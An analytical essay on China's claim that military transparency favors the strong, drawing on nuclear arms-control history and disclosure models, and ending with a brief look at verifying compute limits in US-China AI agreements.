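# Does China's argument that transparency favors the strong apply to AI?

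## What has China argued about transparency and power?

Chinese officials and scholars have long argued, in disputes over nuclear weapons, that transparency favors the strong. They reason that a powerful state frightens its rivals by showing its weapons, while a weak state that does so reveals where to strike. The question is less clear-cut for artificial intelligence (AI), because the best Chinese models come close to the American ones but China has far less of the advanced computing power used to train and run them.

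In arms control, transparency means a state deliberately disclosing to a rival what it intends, has or is doing. Rivals also learn a good deal without consent through independent observation, such as satellites, trade data or spying, which a government can make harder but cannot refuse. Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, for example through inspections and data exchanges. A government can be transparent without an agreement by publishing a figure, but others don't have to believe it.

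The argument comes out of a very unequal nuclear relationship. China exploded its first nuclear device on October 16, 1964, immediately promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, and kept a small arsenal for half a century. Wu Riqiang, now a professor of international relations at Tsinghua University in Beijing, put it at about 240 warheads in *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013), when the United States and Russia had thousands each. Wu has both explained and criticized Chinese nuclear secrecy.

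A nuclear state can be open about its intentions, meaning when and why it would use its weapons, or about its capabilities, meaning how many it has, of what kind, and where. Chinese officials give priority to openness about intentions. Chinese scholars often point out that Washington worries about North Korean nuclear weapons but not British ones, and conclude that hostility must matter more than numbers. Western scholars reply that armed forces change slowly, whereas a policy can change quickly and may be a deception from the start. The reply has some merit, because inspectors cannot verify a promise about a future war.

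### The argument in Chinese texts

In a chapter of the Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (2016), Wu traces the official position to a working paper that China gave the United Nations Disarmament Commission in 1991. Its rule was that openness must not reduce any state's security. Two years later Peng Qingyuan, a member of the Standing Committee of China's legislature, told a conference of parliamentarians in New Delhi that the countries with the largest and most advanced arsenals had a duty to disclose first. Neither statement yet amounts to the argument that transparency helps the strong and harms the weak, since one could ask the strong to go first out of fairness alone.

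By the late 2000s Chinese writers were making that further claim openly. *China's Emerging Debate on Military Transparency* (Kardon 2010) collects several examples. In one, Lu Yin, a researcher at the Chinese military's National Defense University, said that "obviously, transparency is in favor of the strong, as deterrence," and added that stronger countries use transparency to put pressure on weak ones.

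*Strategic Transparency* (Teng, 2012), an essay in the state-run English-language weekly *Beijing Review*, gives the fullest short version of China's argument for foreign readers. Teng Jianqun was a research fellow at the China Institute of International Studies, a think tank in Beijing. He argued that no country is fully open, citing the F-117 stealth fighter, which the United States developed in deep secrecy to have a trump card in war. He added that China keeps only a minimal nuclear deterrent, and that making the arsenal public would "undoubtedly invalidate that deterrent."

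Later in the Beijing Review essay, Teng argued more generally that a militarily strong country achieves strategic deterrence by revealing its capabilities, while a weaker one becomes even more vulnerable by exposing its limited resources. He concluded that the two should not be judged by the same standard, and that weaker countries are naturally wary when powerful ones demand openness. To illustrate how Chinese strategists handle openness and opacity, he told a story from the classic novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. Zhuge Liang, prime minister of the kingdom of Shu, faces a formidable enemy with an empty fortress and defeats it by making it believe the fortress is full of traps and ambushes.

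The story of Zhuge Liang's empty fortress is an odd choice for the nuclear case. Zhuge Liang had to hide that he had nothing. China had real missiles, and needed its rivals to believe in them without knowing how many there were or where. A rival that suspected China had no missiles would be more tempted to attack. The essay thus conflates two uses of secrecy, concealing weakness and protecting a small force, which call for different disclosures.

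Fu Cong, then head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, gave a more exact defense in an October 2020 interview with the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*. The ministry published the transcript as *Director-General FU Cong's Interview with Kommersant* (2020). Fu separated transparency about doctrine from transparency about numbers. On doctrine, he called China the most open of all the nuclear-weapon states because its promise not to use nuclear weapons first has no conditions. On numbers, he said China must keep a "certain degree of ambiguity" so that its deterrent stays effective. He would not confirm any estimate of the arsenal, including the American defense department's figure in the low 200s and an American negotiator's figure of 1,000, which the interviewer raised.

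Only some of Fu's reasons concern weakness. He cited the small size of China's force beside the roughly 6,000 warheads he ascribed to the United States. But he also cited American conduct: Washington's refusal to renounce first use, its missile defenses, and its plans to put intermediate-range missiles near China. Britain and France have small arsenals too, but Fu said that they have strong allies and China does not. He concluded that nobody can expect China to be open about both doctrine and numbers under such conditions. By this reasoning, a change in American conduct could make China more open even if the balance of weapons stayed the same.

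The government restated the position in November 2025 in a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), which also discusses AI. In the section on nuclear weapons, the government argues that states should adopt transparency voluntarily and in line with their national conditions, and that transparency should support mutual trust and take account of each country's security. It considers openness about intentions and policies to have "the most practical significance" in the present international situation. It presents its no-first-use promise as the most practical measure of all, and asks the countries with the largest arsenals to make deep cuts first. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, read this as a refusal of demands for more openness about capabilities and locations. Rust, a China analyst at the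 Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, did not think the refusal was a bad sign, because a sudden end to secrecy might mean that China was abandoning its defensive posture.

### Why a small arsenal gains from uncertainty

China's diplomatic language rests on military reasoning that does not depend on Chinese culture or on who is right about intentions. A state that has promised never to strike first deters enemies through its ability to retaliate. An enemy considering a surprise attack must therefore judge whether any of that state's weapons would survive to be used in return.

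If an attack destroys 95 of every 100 weapons, a state with 6,000 warheads keeps 300, which is more than enough to ruin the attacker even if the attacker knows the total. A state with 240 keeps only 12, so what the attacker knows can decide the outcome. With exact coordinates, the attacker can send several warheads at each target and push the number of survivors toward zero. Without them, some targets escape. An attacker that doesn't know the total can't tell whether it has found every weapon, even when it has. A state with a small arsenal therefore has reason to hide the number of its weapons as well as their locations.

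Wu uses the term "first strike uncertainty", from the literature on South Asia, for the probability that a state which attacks first will suffer nuclear retaliation. This probability need not be high to deter an attack, because the damage would be so great. He cites McGeorge Bundy, the American national security adviser of the 1960s, who wrote that an attacker would need a kill rate very near 100 percent to feel safe. Wu thinks some scholars are too optimistic about how little doubt is enough to deter an attack, and that others wrongly assume the United States has perfect intelligence. In his reading of the history, foreign governments began to believe China could retaliate once it had weapons that it could deliver and could partly protect by moving and hiding them.

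States that can be sure of retaliating do not need this uncertainty. Wu lists four ways to reach that position: a very large arsenal, very quiet submarines with at least one always at sea, missiles in silos ready to launch on warning of an attack, and mobile missiles that keep moving at random. In 2013 China had none of these. Its submarines were noisy, its mobile missiles stayed in garrison or underground in peacetime, and it kept most warheads apart from the missiles. It relied on concealment and limited mobility to create first-strike uncertainty.

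Washington and Moscow traded data on the number and location of their strategic weapons and agreed not to hide them from each other's satellites, because each had enough for some to survive an attack. Britain and France have small arsenals, but according to Wu's chapter, they lose nothing by publishing the number of their missiles, because an enemy that knows the total still cannot find the submarine. The size of an arsenal therefore matters less than the slogan about strong and weak suggests. Disclosure endangers a state whose weapons survive only because the enemy knows too little about them, but a weak state with better-hidden weapons can safely publish how many it has.

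The effect of transparency also depends on which facts a state discloses. In the 2016 chapter, Wu thinks China would harm itself by revealing the exact number of its warheads, where it stores and deploys them, or the precise range, accuracy, trajectories and guidance systems of its missiles, because a rival could use any of these details to plan a disarming strike or build countermeasures. He sees no harm in disclosing a rough total, which was then no more than 300 warheads. He also doesn't object to naming missiles under development or announcing flight tests, which he thinks may even help by showing a rival that China could retaliate. He recommended that Beijing publish an upper limit of 300 or 500 warheads and announce nearly all its strategic missile tests, mostly afterward.

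China has never completely concealed the size of its arsenal. Wu himself calculated limits on it from outside estimates of China's nuclear material. With 1.8 tons of weapons-grade plutonium and 16 tons of highly enriched uranium, and using 4 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium for each warhead, China could have made between 450 and 640 warheads. Allowing for reserves of material, he estimated the total at roughly 200 to 300. A rival with better intelligence could presumably do at least as well. So official silence hid the exact number, but not the order of magnitude for anyone who trusted the calculation.

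Some foreign estimates of China's nuclear arsenal have been far too high. A research team at Georgetown University believed that China had 3,000 nuclear weapons, and the Russian general Viktor Yesin put the figure at 1,600 to 1,800. Wu calls such numbers baseless, and the size of China's fissile material stock supports him. But he also reports that inflated estimates led some foreign scholars to reject further cuts in their own countries' arsenals. Wu argues that overestimation helps stability, because each side sees its own weaknesses more clearly than the other's, so both hold back from war. That may be true in a crisis, but between crises overestimation can persuade a rival to build more weapons, and China then faces a larger threat than the one its secrecy was meant to protect it from.

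### Arms control from the weaker side

China's secrecy about its nuclear numbers is part of a wider distrust of arms control, which *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (Wu, 2025) explains by the country's history. Washington and Moscow took up arms control because of what the economist Thomas Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, in which either side might strike merely because it expected the other to. They used hotlines, launch notifications and regular talks to calm that fear. China's leaders, by contrast, decided to build nuclear weapons in January 1955 after American nuclear threats during the Korean War, and they faced further threats in the Taiwan Strait crises of the 1950s and from the Soviet Union in 1969. Wu argues that a state in that position puts building a force that can retaliate ahead of reassuring its enemies. *Keeping Pace with the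 Times* (Wu, 2025) describes the resulting tradition as one that protects military modernization and keeps a high level of secrecy.

Attempts to ban nuclear testing did the most to entrench this view. In 1963 Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed on a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere. They tried without success to bring in China, which had not yet tested a nuclear weapon. That July the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, ran an editorial titled "Exposing the Nuclear Fraud of the United States", which Fan Jishe cites in his chapter of the Carnegie volume. Beijing saw later proposals from the same powers in the same way, as rules for everyone else written by countries that had already learned what they needed from testing.

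In 1996 China nonetheless signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions. By then the United States had carried out 1,050 tests, more than 23 times China's 45. Although the ban applied equally to both countries, it worked as a freeze, a limit that preserves the leader's advantage by fixing the current balance. Wu writes that the treaty locked the Chinese program at a low technical level, especially in warhead reliability and the design of new warheads.

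The example is strong, though it does not show that China always refuses such terms. China has not ratified the treaty, which Fu blamed on American talk of resuming tests. But he also said that China had kept its own moratorium on testing and was helping others check the ban by sending live data to the international monitoring system. Wu treats the disparity in test numbers as a grievance, while the State Council Information Office's 2025 white paper presents China's small number of tests as proof that it does not want to provoke an arms race.

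China's objection to the test ban is about limits, and its argument that transparency hurts the weaker side is about disclosure, but verification involves both. A state that accepts a freeze and the inspectors who enforce it gives up the chance to catch up and lets the leader examine how far behind it is. This helps explain a long-standing Chinese distrust of arms control, described by the Carnegie Endowment (2020), as something strong states dictate and weak ones have to put up with.

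### What China shows, and whether a stronger China should show more

China does disclose military capabilities, sometimes through public displays. It first paraded its strategic missiles in 1984 and showed new ones in 1999, 2009 and 2015, with television commentators naming the missiles from 2009 on. It has an agreement with Russia on notifying missile launches, and in September 2024 it told relevant countries in advance that it would fire an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. These disclosures don't contradict the argument as Wu refined it, because a parade or test flight proves that a missile exists without revealing how many there are or where they are kept.

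Chinese commentators had once treated deterrence by display as something bullies do. By 2010 the *Global Times*, a party newspaper, was running the headline "Transparent drills add edge to deterrence". Kardon concluded that the reasoning that had justified secrecy when China was weak was beginning to support openness as it grew stronger. He had doubts about the quality of that openness. The parade of October 2009 presented 52 new weapons systems, but informed foreign observers were not persuaded that the military could use them well in combat. He suggested that carefully scripted displays may even have been safer for China, if realistic exercises would have revealed how little some of the equipment could do.

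China's openness in the 1980s and 1990s is harder to explain with the weaker-side argument. Wu reports that American visitors saw almost all of China's nuclear weapons research facilities and its test sites, and met the designers. Chinese officials knew that the delegations included intelligence officers but let them in because relations were good. The exchanges ended after the Cox Report, a 1999 US congressional report, accused China of stealing American warhead designs. China was far weaker then than it is today, yet it disclosed far more to the strongest state in the world. Trust explains this better than the balance of forces does, which supports the official claim that trust has to come before transparency. China has also never refused all forms of transparency. After the Chemical Weapons Convention was concluded, its government and companies welcomed on-site inspections, while the US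 Senate attached restrictions to them.

China's arsenal has since grown from about 260 warheads in 2015 to about 600 in 2025, according to outside estimates cited by Wu. In 2013 Wu wrote that China's silos were invisible on Google Earth, but commercial satellite images now show three new fields with 320 silos for intercontinental missiles. China's six ballistic missile submarines have reportedly begun continuous patrols. Outsiders can now observe much of what secrecy once protected, and China has moved closer to the larger numbers and continuous submarine patrols that make secrecy less necessary.

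The growth also tests the claim that openness about intentions is enough. In 2020 Fu said that China did not find it necessary "even to enlarge too much its nuclear forces", and insisted that its policy of minimum deterrence would not change. *American hostility means China can’t come clean on its nuclear arsenal*, Lo's article in the *South China Morning Post*, reported that the American defense department was forecasting at the time that the arsenal would at least double within a decade. If the estimates are right, the stock more than doubled in five years. Fu may have been sincere, since the minimum needed for deterrence rises with the threat, and 600 warheads remain far below the American total. But the American forecast of capabilities, made without China's help, was a better guide for a rival's planning than Fu's statement of intentions.

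Wu concludes that China should stop seeing arms control only as a means of restraint and accept, drawing on the Soviet-American experience and the war in Ukraine, that nuclear powers share an interest in avoiding an accidental war or an arms race. He proposes talks, launch notifications and some transparency, but not numerical limits, which he says most observers consider unrealistic while China remains so far behind. He also sets conditions for Washington. It should restrain both its offensive weapons and its missile defenses, accept that each country is vulnerable to the other, and stop trying to shame China into talks, as the first Trump administration did in 2020 without result.

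Critics argue that China's secrecy has outlasted the weakness that justified it, and Wu himself supplied much of the evidence. In the 2016 chapter, he calls heavy secrecy rational for the embattled China of the early decades but shows that it persisted through inertia. No map gave the address of the missile force's headquarters, although foreign officials had visited it. China lacked proper declassification procedures, so secrets tended to stay secret forever. Ministries gained nothing from releasing information, and a closed political culture put little pressure on them to do so. Yang Chengjun, another Chinese scholar whom Wu cites, attributed excessive secrecy to a lack of confidence. None of these causes depends on whether China's missiles could survive an attack, so they would keep a strong China secretive too.

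Li Bin, a Chinese arms control expert, argued that as nuclear weapons become harder to destroy, their safety will depend on keeping their locations secret and no longer on keeping their number secret. If he is right, China should by now be able to publish a total at little risk, and vulnerability does not explain its continued refusal. Wu answered in 2025 that Chinese strategists are still not sure their forces would survive a first strike, given American work on the planned Golden Dome missile defense and on weapons that can destroy missiles on the ground. Rust thought that growing confidence might still make voluntary steps to reduce nuclear risks possible. The white paper the government published that November did not include the ceiling on warheads that Wu had hoped for.

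## When does disclosure hurt the weaker side, and when does it help?

Disclosure can hurt or help the weaker side, depending on what it reveals and what the rival believed before, so the slogan that transparency favors the strong is not always true. For a small nuclear arsenal, the main danger is that a rival learns where to strike. But a weaker state can also lose without revealing any target, if the rival had overestimated its strength and left it alone for that reason. It can gain if the rival had underestimated it.

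### Bluffs and hidden strength

Britain was a great power between the world wars, but it had specific military weaknesses it wanted to hide. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) cites British cabinet papers from 1932 and 1933 on proposals for international inspection of armaments. The Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, opposed inspection because some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. Its minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers worried less about revealing where an enemy might strike than about the reaction of France, which Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty to protect from a German attack. They feared that France would stop relying on the promise if inspectors exposed how little Britain had.

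China made the opposite choice in Korea in 1950 and hid its strength. In late November the American command in the Far East estimated that no more than about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" were in North Korea, facing over 440,000 United Nations troops. China had moved in more than 300,000, hiding every man and animal from aircraft by day. General Douglas MacArthur launched an offensive that he expected to end the war by Christmas, and a Chinese counterattack defeated it. Schelling found the secrecy hard to explain. If China wanted to keep the Americans away from its border, openly sending in a large force early might have persuaded them to stop at Pyongyang. Instead, China achieved a great tactical surprise in a war that it might have been able to prevent.

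### One rival, two responses

A small example shows how the same disclosure can help or hurt the weaker side. In it, a stronger state does not know whether its rival is slightly behind in some technology ("near") or far behind, and it assigns probability q to "near". The payoffs are illustrative and are not estimates for the United States or China.

In the first case, the stronger state chooses between pressing its rival for concessions and bargaining with it. It gets 10 from pressing a far rival, which has to give in, and −6 from pressing a near one, which can resist. It gets 0 from bargaining with either. If the rival is near with probability q, pressing yields 10(1 − q) − 6q on average, which is above zero when q is below 0.625. The weaker state is assumed to prefer bargaining to being pressed, whether it is near or far.

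At q = 0.5 the stronger state expects to gain 2 from pressing, so it presses. If the rival is near, this mistake hurts both states, and the rival can prevent it by proving its strength. At q = 0.7 the stronger state expects to lose 1.2 from pressing, so it bargains instead. A far rival then gets better terms than it would if the stronger state knew how far behind it was, so it benefits from staying silent. The Admiralty was in much the same position.

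The stronger state always does better if it knows the truth, because it can then press far rivals and bargain with near ones. Knowing the truth raises its expected payoff by 3 at either belief, from 2 to 5 at q = 0.5 and from 0 to 3 at q = 0.7. Strong states therefore have reason to demand transparency whether or not it harms the weak. A weaker state that treats the demand itself as evidence of a trap will sometimes refuse a disclosure that would have helped it.

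In the second case the stronger state is considering denial, which means withholding inputs to hold a rival back, as with export controls on chips. Tighter controls cost it 3, for example in lost sales. They gain it 8 against a near rival, which might otherwise catch up, but only 1 against a far one, which was not close to catching up. The average gain is 8q + (1 − q), which exceeds the cost when q is above 2/7, or about 0.29, so at q = 0.5 the stronger state tightens the controls. The near rival, which wanted to prove its strength in the first case, now wants to look far, because tighter controls against a far rival would cost the stronger state more than they gain it.

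This result depends on the assumption that controls achieve more against a near rival. If a near rival could replace the missing inputs with its own products and one further behind could not, controls might achieve more against the latter, and a weaker state would again want to look strong.

Governments can press a rival and deny it inputs at the same time. If the two decisions don't affect each other, the numbers combine like this:

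| Belief that the rival is near (q) | Pressing or bargaining | Controls | What changes if the rival proves it is near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/7 | Presses | Leaves them alone | The pressing ends, but controls tighten |
| Between 2/7 and 0.625 | Presses | Tightens | The pressing ends, and controls stay tight |
| Above 0.625 | Bargains | Tightens | Nothing |

A rival in the middle band is worst off, because it faces both pressure and tighter controls. It would do better if the stronger state were surer that it was strong, or surer that it was weak. With these numbers, the "certain degree of ambiguity" that Fu Cong defended for nuclear weapons would be the worst policy. But if tighter controls cost 6 instead of 3, the stronger state would tighten them only when q was above 5/7, or about 0.71. When q was between 0.625 and 0.71, the rival would face neither pressure nor tighter controls,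 so ambiguity would be the best policy.

The rival is the weaker side in every version of the example, so weakness alone does not determine whether disclosure hurts it. That depends on how the stronger state would respond and what it believed beforehand. The example treats controls as all or nothing, but in practice they come in degrees. If a rival in the middle band proves its strength, controls that were already tight might be tightened further.

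### Why states hide strength

Strong states also keep secrets, often because they fear what a rival would do with the knowledge. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) discusses military capabilities that may stop working once the opponent knows about them. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and kept this secret because it feared the Soviets would make the submarines quieter. A spy ring revealed the secret to the Soviets, and the Americans needed years to recover even part of the ability.

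A government with such a capability cannot easily use it to deter a rival. If the government keeps it secret, the rival does not know there is anything to fear, and if the government merely claims to have it, the rival may not believe the claim. A demonstration would be convincing but could also show the rival how to build a countermeasure. Green and Long suggest that governments deciding whether to reveal a capability consider how unique it is and how easily the rival could counter it. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare program called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet military command. Secrecy made sense for this program because the Soviets could apparently have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. By contrast, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States revealed that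 it had intercepted the voice traffic of Soviet air defenses. That ability was useful but not unique, and the Soviets would have found it expensive to change their procedures.

Green and Long generalize this in *Conceal or Reveal?*, a later article in *International Security*. They expect states to be more likely to reveal a secret capability if they could replace it and if the rival may be unable to respond. Their historical evidence comes from Cold War submarine hunting, so it covers only one kind of warfare between two very large powers. The logic also applies to the weaker side, which has less to fear from showing strength if the response would be slow, expensive or ineffective. In the example above, raising the cost of controls from 3 to 6 raised the belief at which the stronger state would use them from 2/7 to 5/7.

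States can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it does it. Green and Long describe how the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were real while feeding them false details about the technology. Holmes (2020), reviewing their article in *Article Review 145*, argues for this approach. A navy can convince others that it can hit ships at a given distance while keeping the missile's technical data secret. Teng Jianqun uses the F-117 stealth aircraft as an example of American secrecy, but War on the Rocks' *Selective Disclosure* counts its later unveiling among the successful American disclosures of the Cold War. Such disclosures can make a rival doubt its own weapons and waste money on the wrong ones.

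Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* (2009) uses a formal model to explain why a state might hide strength that could have deterred a war. One state, which is either weak or strong, makes a demand, and the other accepts it or fights. Before fighting, the second state can pay to mobilize more forces. This is worth the cost only against a strong opponent, so it mobilizes only if the probability it assigns to facing one is above a threshold. The threshold is (c − w)/(s − w), where c is the cost of mobilizing and w and s are its benefits against a weak and a strong opponent. The threshold in the denial case has the same form, (3 − 1)/(8 − 1) = 2/7.

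In this model, the strong state wants to look strong during the talks, to get a better settlement, but if the talks fail it wants to face an opponent who thinks it is weak and has not mobilized. Slantchev shows that the strong state sometimes makes a large demand, which reveals its strength, and sometimes copies the modest demand of a weak state. If the opponent accepts the modest demand, the strong state settles for less than it could have had.

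Feints become rarer as the advantage of catching the opponent unprepared grows. An opponent with more to lose from being unprepared mobilizes on slighter suspicion, so deceiving it gains less. Feints become more common when mobilizing is expensive.

Slantchev concludes that the absence of a costly signal, such as a visible mobilization, does not prove weakness. The Korean case fits the model but doesn't confirm it. Some scholars think China's threats were credible and Washington wrongly dismissed them, while others think China wanted the fight, in which case there would be nothing to explain. Slantchev rejects both accounts. Hiding the army concealed China's strength, but China also had a simpler reason to do it, because American aircraft might have destroyed the army before it could fight.

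### What a rival infers from silence

In a well-known economic result, by contrast, silence is a sign of weakness. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed it in separate papers in 1981. Suppose ten sellers have goods ranging in quality from 1 to 10, and each can prove the quality for free. If buyers assume that a silent seller's goods are average, at 5.5, every seller from 6 upward does better by showing proof. The remaining silent sellers now have an average quality of 3, so the 4 and the 5 show proof as well. This continues until only the worst seller has no reason to speak, so buyers can take silence as bad news.

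The result holds only if the seller can easily provide convincing proof. Buyers must also know that the seller has the information and be suspicious enough to ask why it is missing. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman who shows a chart on which one model has a lower lifetime cost. A wary customer would wonder about the charts he did not show.

In the first case of the example, where the stronger state presses or bargains, this reasoning works well at q = 0.5. A near rival proves its strength to avoid being pressed, so the stronger state can safely press a rival that stays silent. The reasoning works less well at q = 0.7. The stronger state already bargains without proof, so a near rival gains nothing by proving its strength and won't do so if proof has any downside. The stronger state then can't tell from silence whether a rival is near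 or far, so a far rival can stay silent and avoid pressure.

That protection is fragile because it depends on whether a near rival would also have kept quiet. Suppose a near rival would have proved its strength half the time anyway, out of pride or for commercial reasons. When the stronger state sees silence, its belief that the rival is near should fall from 0.7 to 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54. This is below the threshold of 0.625, so the stronger state presses.

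People do not infer bad news from silence as readily as the theory assumes. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran laboratory experiments in which one player held information and could choose whether to disclose it to another. The informed players disclosed good news but withheld bad news, although the theory predicts that they would disclose all but the very worst. Many of the uninformed players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Governments rarely get such feedback about a rival's secrets, so silence may protect a weak state better than the theory implies.

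Military analysts can also make the opposite mistake and take silence as a sign of strength, as the inflated foreign estimates of China's arsenal show. An experiment with volunteers cannot show which mistake governments make more often.

A rival also learns little from a state's silence when disclosure would be dangerous for any state in the same position. A small nuclear power that refuses to give the locations of its missiles may have many or few, because disclosure would expose targets either way. China has refused to publish a warhead total both when its arsenal was small and as it grew, so a rival can learn little from the refusal about the arsenal's current size.

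### Proving strength and proving weakness

In the denial case, the far rival is the one that would want to disclose its position. If it could prove that it was far behind, the stronger state would drop controls that bring it a loss of 3 and a gain of only 1, so both would benefit. A near rival could not offer the same proof, and its silence would reveal that it was near, as in the market with ten sellers.

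Weakness is much harder to prove than strength. A runner who finishes a mile in four minutes has proved he can run that fast, but one who takes six may have been holding back. Similarly, a state can demonstrate a weapon or technology by using it where others can check the result, but it can always show less than it has. A rival worried about the worst case will therefore give little weight to a poor performance.

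A far rival under denial therefore can't get the controls lifted by telling the truth about its weakness, because a near rival would make the same claim and the stronger state has no reason to believe either of them. A near rival in the first case can prove its strength by demonstrating it. But a demonstration establishes only a minimum, leaving open how often the rival could repeat the feat, how much it cost, and what else the rival can do.

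To prove that it is weak, a state would have to let its rival look everywhere it might be hiding something. Coe and Vaynman think this is possible in principle, since inspectors who could go anywhere at any time without notice would be certain to detect a violation. Iraq could not persuade Washington that it had suspended its banned weapons programs, in their account because it feared what such inspectors would learn about Saddam Hussein's security. A rival can sometimes establish weakness by observing it independently, if the thing in question is large and hard to move. The weaker state then has no need to prove anything, and secrecy would not help it.

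### Inspections that reveal too much

The problem is more acute in an arms control agreement, because each side wants evidence that the other is not cheating. Access sufficient to prove compliance may also reveal weaknesses that the inspecting side could exploit, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency-security trade-off. In their model, one state could arm, and the other could respond by attacking or building up its own forces. Both would be better off with a deal that spares them the expense. The deal must give the second state a high enough chance of detecting cheating without revealing so much that that state would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement.

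Suppose cheating is so tempting that inspectors need a 60 percent chance of detecting it to deter it (the percentages here are invented). If access that gives more than a 40 percent chance would also reveal enough to make an attack attractive, no level of inspection meets both requirements and there is no deal. If the danger began only at 80 percent, any level between 60 and 80 would work. Coe and Vaynman show that without the security problem some deal is always possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because the arming state could open up until cheating became too risky.

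The British case shows how this differs between weapons. Warships were huge, took years to build and usually stood in open yards, so governments could count them through spies and the press. The great powers agreed on naval limits without inspections. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military work, and countries with conscription could expand their armies quickly, so limits on air and land forces would have needed inspectors. Britain refused them partly because they would have revealed how poorly armed it was. The United States also feared that inspections might show Japan too much about American defenses in the Philippines.

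How bad the trade-off is depends partly on what else inspectors would see. Reactors and enrichment plants are few and large, so inspectors can check a ban on producing nuclear material without seeing much else. A ban on turning the material into weapons is harder to check, because the work could be done at many military bases, which inspectors would have to enter. Closed societies also have more to lose from the same inspection. An inspector learns little that isn't already public in a country where the press is free and private firms own the relevant sites, but far more where the government controls the news and the military runs the sites.

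A strong state with a closed political system might lose more from inspection than a weak state with an open one, although China's argument tends to conflate being closed with being weak. If so, China's reluctance to admit inspectors would not necessarily fade as its weapons improve. This is consistent with Wu Riqiang's finding that much of China's nuclear secrecy persisted through inertia.

Coe and Vaynman think the trade-off is less severe if states can see more from a distance, as satellites let them do during the Cold War, or if they use a third party that reports only whether a state is complying. A third party works only if both sides trust it to be fair and to keep their secrets. Narrower inspections can also help. For the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, the negotiators agreed on a factory sensor that could identify a banned missile without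 revealing details of other missiles.

There is good evidence that the trade-off matters, but not of how often it decides the outcome. Coe and Vaynman studied Iraq, the great powers between the wars and the two Cold War superpowers, whose arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. They find the problem in all three settings, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to one period. Earlier scholars put more blame on domestic opponents of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that such opponents are hard to satisfy only because governments refuse the intrusive inspections that would reassure them. This is plausible, but opponents can also raise their demands each time a government meets them.

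In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies both ideas to AI agreements. His example is a deal requiring the United States and China to declare in advance any AI training run that would use more than an agreed amount of computing power. To check compliance, a monitor might ask for inventories of chips, records of their use and details of the training itself. From these it could also learn how quickly a state can mobilize its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Daley adds that better tools for analyzing such data would catch more cheating but also allow more guesses about everything else, so a state might offer less access as the tools improved. Domestic critics on both sides could then cite the remaining uncertainty to demand more.

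Daley also suggests that both sides might accept such a deal if neither expected a small lead to last, because monitoring would help them avoid surprises and the cost of an emergency response. But if a large enough lead could become permanent, monitoring would warn the state that was behind while it still had time to react. That state would then have reason to welcome disclosure and the leader would have reason to refuse it, which reverses their usual positions.

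## What happened when other weaker states hid their weakness?

In the 1950s the Soviet Union was in much the same position as China was later. It had nuclear weapons but few means of delivering them to the United States, while American bombers could reach Soviet cities from bases in Europe and Asia. At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each country would let the other's reconnaissance planes photograph its territory so that neither had to fear a surprise attack. Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, dismissed the idea as a spying scheme.

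He had a point, because Moscow could already learn much about American bases from newspapers, maps and congressional hearings, and so would have gained much less from the flights than Washington. But his refusal did not prevent aerial photography for long. In July 1956 the United States began flying U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union without permission, at heights that Soviet air defenses could not yet reach.

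### The missile gap

Soviet leaders went beyond secrecy and claimed weapons they did not have. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and within weeks it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In February 1959 Khrushchev announced that his country had organized the mass production of such missiles. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) history by Parkinson and Potter, reports that the agency's own analysts accepted this as fact in a paper four months later. Americans called the Soviet lead they feared the "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1958 and 1960.

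In February 1960 the American intelligence agencies agreed on a forecast of how many launchers the Soviets would have ready. The Air Force thought the later figures too low. Parkinson and Potter set both forecasts beside the numbers that analysts established afterward:

| Middle of | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
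| 1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 |
| 1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |

The joint forecast for 1961 was at least 35 times too high, even though nobody had seen a finished launch site outside the test range. In the spring of 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected locations and could confirm only the range itself. The Air Force concluded that the cameras had missed the rest. The CIA's missile analysts were less sure, because they estimated that a large program would need up to 500,000 construction workers, who should have left traces. But the U-2 had covered only part of the country, and the Soviets kept testing their first missile, the SS-6, so the analysts assumed that they would deploy it widely. Moscow had in fact decided to build very few, because the SS-6 was too unwieldy, and to wait for a better missile.

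American observation of the Soviet Union then got worse before it improved. On May 1, 1960, the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, which ended the flights. That August, US intelligence agencies disagreed about how many intercontinental missiles the Soviets would have by mid-1963. Their estimates were 200, 400 and 700, and even the lowest was more than twice the true number.

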